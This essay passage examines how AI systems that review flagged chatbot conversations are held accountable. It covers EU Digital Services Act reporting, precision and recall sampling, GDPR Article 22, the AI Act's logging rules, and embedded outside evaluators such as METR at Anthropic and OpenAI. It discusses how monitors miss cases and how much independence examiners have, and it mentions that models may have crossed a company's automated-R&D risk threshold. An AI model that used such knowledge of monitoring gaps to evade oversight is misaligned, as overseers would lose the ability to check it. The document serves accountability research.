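Masking is harder in safety review than in Project Lily because the personal details can be the evidence. In the lobby case, the building's address and the time of day help show whether the man has a real plan. Replacing his manager's name with one label throughout would remove less evidence, since the reviewer could still tell that every complaint was about the same person. The company would have to keep the original text for a human investigator, who might need the name to warn the manager.

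A company can test all these limits with Mehta's method. It could plant invented names and phone numbers in test conversations, send them through the reviewer, and search for them in its verdicts, outgoing traffic and logs, and in the answers of any model later trained on the material. An exact search would miss a paraphrase, so people would also have to read some of the output and try to identify whom it described.

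## EU moderation law and the labs' outside examiners

A company that tests its own AI reviewer for misses and leaks can keep a bad result to itself. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) limits this secrecy for online services that moderate their users' content. It has applied in full since February 2024, so there is now evidence of what companies disclose when the law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to admit outside examiners voluntarily.

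### Five duties in the Digital Services Act

| Article | What the company must do | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish a yearly report on its moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | Online intermediaries, except small ones |
| 17 | Tell an affected user why it restricted their content or account, and whether automation was involved | Services that store users' content |
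| 20 | Accept complaints for six months and have qualified staff supervise the answers | Platforms that spread users' content to the public |
| 24 | Send its statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database | The same platforms |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Suppose the man who asked about the lobby lived in Dublin and OpenAI banned him. If these articles covered his chat, OpenAI would have to tell him which rule he had broken and whether software had detected the violation or decided on the ban. If he complained, OpenAI could not let software alone decide the outcome.

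Article 20 also lets someone who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up. But this only helps if other people see the content, and no one else saw the man's question to the chatbot.

### What counts as an error rate

Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that the law does not specify how to measure accuracy or on what data, so a company could comply by reporting a figure that means very little.

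The worked example with 10 million conversations shows the problem with judging a detector by how often it is right. The detector is right 99.9% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read to mean precision and recall. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a tool catches, or 100% minus the miss rate, so it takes just as much work to estimate as the miss rate. To reduce that work, they recommend stratified sampling, in which the company groups the unflagged material by a classifier's risk score and reads a larger share of the high-scoring groups.

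In the worked example, the detector misses five dangerous conversations. If four of them are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, staff who read a random 3,000 of that group would find about one, and each one found would represent about 3.3 in the group. A random 3,000 from all the unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain none. Staff would still need to read some conversations from the low-scoring groups, where the fifth one is.

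OpenAI's first report under the law shows how vague a company's answer could be. The *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error but gives no error rate. It says a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test that combined precision and recall, but it omits the starting score. The improvement could be from 0.2 to 0.28 or from 0.6 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

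The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest services, has since imposed a common reporting template. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Maynard combined reports from 30 large services for the second half of 2025 in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* and found that these reports were the first to follow the template fully, including precision and recall for automated detection.

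These numbers still depend on who decided which cases were harmful. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that automated systems "do not believe that they make mistakes", so counting their actions cannot reveal their errors. If a company used one AI model to grade another, its published recall could leave out every harmful case that both models missed.

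### Which duties reach chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on which of their services the EU's Digital Services Act covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ordinary ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers, alongside search, custom versions of ChatGPT and a developer forum. It says users can challenge certain decisions under Article 20. It discusses automated tools in two sentences, and the figures are in separate data files.

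Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service, and its overview does not list every feature that Anthropic considers covered. A user in Dublin might therefore have a statutory right to complain about one company's chatbot but only a contractual appeal against another's, even if both companies use the same kind of AI reviewer.

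On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status that requires risk assessments, yearly audits and access for outside researchers. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so the added duties did not yet apply in early December. For the first group of large services, audits were published about 19 months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in spring 2028.

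The designation rests on 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. However, a company must also assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one.

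If it is, OpenAI would have to assess how its handling of flagged conversations affects public security and users' mental health, and vetted researchers could request data on that handling. If it isn't, the auditors might examine how ChatGPT ranks websites and not look at the AI reviewer.

### What the public database contains

The Commission opened its database of moderation decisions in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed the first 100 days, when eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements of reasons. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details, and some submissions conflicted with the platforms' own transparency reports. The study concluded that self-reporting on this scale raised doubts about the data's reliability.

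*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and attributed some of their inconsistency to the form, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a later study of the same database, also found inconsistent entries. It adds that the data does not show the content's language, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a platform makes more mistakes in Maltese than in English.

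The share of automated decisions is similarly hard to interpret. The form lets platforms classify a decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. If an AI reviewer recommends a ban and an employee approves it, a platform could call the decision partially automated whether the employee spent ten seconds on it or an hour investigating. Two platforms that work in much the same way could also report very different shares.

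A database entry is also a poor substitute for an audit trail. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the form against ten questions about what a decision record should preserve, then graded 25 real statements, one per platform. Every published statement names the platform and discloses whether the decision was automated. Only five of the 25 explicitly stated that the content was not illegal, which matters if the next step could be a report to the police.

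The study does not treat these gaps as a defect of the database, which must work at enormous scale and exclude personal data. The user may receive a fuller explanation than the public does. But outsiders cannot view the content to check the decision, and the database has no entries for flags that an AI reviewer dismissed on its own, because a dismissal restricts nobody.

### Whether disclosure changed conduct

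Disclosure has changed what companies report. Researchers criticised vague accuracy figures and inconsistent entries, and the Commission's template now requires precision and recall. There is much less evidence that disclosure has improved moderation.

Individual users have won corrections. The DSA lets them take a dispute to an independent body, although the body's decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, says in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that it overturned about two thirds of the platform decisions on restricted goods and services that it could review, and more than half of those on nudity and sexual activity. People usually bring only cases they expect to win, so these figures overstate how often platforms are wrong, but they show that many mistakes remained after the platforms' own checks.

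The campaign group CCDH tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users by posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. CCDH says it got no response to 19 of its 20 reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test was small, but OpenAI names this form in its account of how it complies with the law.

Published totals can also change sharply without explanation. Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the second half of 2025. Its *Transparency Hub* reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, or nearly 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, made it easier to appeal, or become more willing to admit errors. The page does not separate bans by reason or by whether a person confirmed them. HIIG, a German research institute, found the same weakness in DSA reports, which often present moderation decisions, complaints and automated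 deletions as unconnected figures.

Regulators have started to impose large fines, but mostly for reasons other than bad moderation data. PPC Land (2026) lists a €120 million fine on X, partly over its advertising archive, and a €200 million fine on the shopping site Temu for failing to assess the risk of illegal products. The Temu fine came two years after the site's designation. Germany's national regulator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year.

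The audits are supposed to check the data that platforms report about themselves. Zornetta (2026) calls them one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics had long dismissed platforms' reports as public relations that nobody could verify. Nineteen services had to be audited in the first round. KPMG, an accounting firm that compared the audit reports, found that Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated in 2024, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

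This kind of audit tests whether a company has met its legal duties. An auditor could confirm that a platform published a recall figure and had a sound method for calculating it, even if the figure was very low.

### When a machine's score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, for laws that authorise the processing and for explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

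A report to the police would very likely be significant enough. A ban from a chatbot is less certain to be, because one user might lose only some entertainment while another might lose a tool they need for work.

Companies can try to avoid the rule by having a person approve what the machine recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited a similar argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision.

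The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might be unable to hold either company accountable, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

The ruling concerned two organisations, so it does not settle how Article 22 applies when a company's AI reviewer passes cases to the company's own staff. The same reasoning suggests asking how much those staff rely on the AI's verdict. In the worked example, the reviewer forwards about 186 cases, of which 85 or 86 are dangerous. If staff acted against 180 of the 186 users, they would have punished at least 94 harmless people, and it would be hard to argue that they were judging independently. An audit trail that preserves each employee's first verdict, and the time they spent on it, would provide evidence of whether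 they were.

Article 22, like a ban appeal, protects only the person the AI system judges. It can require a human to review a ban, but it gives nobody the right to have a dismissed flag checked.

### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit trail. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

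The EU AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, border control and some police work. Reviewing chatbot conversations for misuse is not on the list. An AI reviewer that assessed suspects on behalf of the police might be covered. One that a bank used to monitor its engineers' behaviour at work might be too, because the list includes systems that evaluate employees' behaviour. An AI company's ordinary reviewer would probably not count as high-risk.

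These duties have also not started. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act leaves the contents of the log fairly open for most high-risk systems, but it is specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and which people verified the result. The same list, with "database" changed to "conversations", would be a reasonable minimum for an AI reviewer, although it would omit the reviewer's reasons for dismissing a flag.

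### Examiners inside the AI companies

Neither law yet enables an outsider to examine an AI reviewer closely. The voluntary arrangements could do so sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. They received company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

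Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the evaluators embedded at the company to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

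| | DSA audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the scope | The law | The access Anthropic grants | An agreement with each assessor |
| Who publishes | The audited company, by law | METR | The assessors |
| Redaction | Allowed in the public version; regulators get everything | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can require it |
| Delay | A legal deadline for publication | No veto over publication | OpenAI can request one |
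| Can the company end it? | No, while the designation lasts | Yes | Yes |

METR published its first results under the new access on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help competitors develop AI faster.

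METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier pilot with four companies, stated that, with listed exceptions, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Deeper access seems to have produced findings that are harder for outsiders to check.

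METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. The section it reviewed was part of the August report, which had disclosed the unscreened contractor chats in a different section.

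Neither company has announced an outside examination of the AI reviewers that handle users' flagged conversations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the closest arrangement, in which the consulting firm Accenture will test the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Those tests could include the classifiers that flag conversations, but they need not include the flagged cases that a reviewer dismissed.

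### Examiners who depend on the company's permission

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The post also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

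Accenture's financial interests raise a similar concern. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and Accenture earns money by helping clients use AI. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

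The usual reply is that outsiders would know even less without these examinations. An examiner under a lab's control might have left out METR's disagreement over the threshold and its statement about the redactions. Payment alone can't be the deciding flaw, since companies also pay for their own DSA audits. The DSA limits the conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the result, restricting other business between auditor and client, and requiring a new auditor after ten years. METR has no comparable protection against losing its access after a critical report.

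Still, disagreeing about a threshold is only a mild test of independence when both sides consider the risk low. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, proposes relying less on the examiner's character. Cotra argues that the science is too immature for an evaluator to certify a company as safe, and wants the evidence published so that others can judge it.

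That proposal is hard to apply to flagged conversations because nobody can publish them. The group descriptions that METR received through Anthropic Insights could not show whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a particular case.

An examiner could control the test without reading every conversation. It could choose the random numbers that select 3,000 dismissed cases, so that Anthropic could not pick easy ones. Trained staff could then read those cases without seeing the AI's verdict. To check their accuracy, the examiner could mix in cases with known answers and read a small share of the 3,000 itself. The examiner could then publish the number of dangerous conversations found, the sample size and any redactions, none of which would identify a user.
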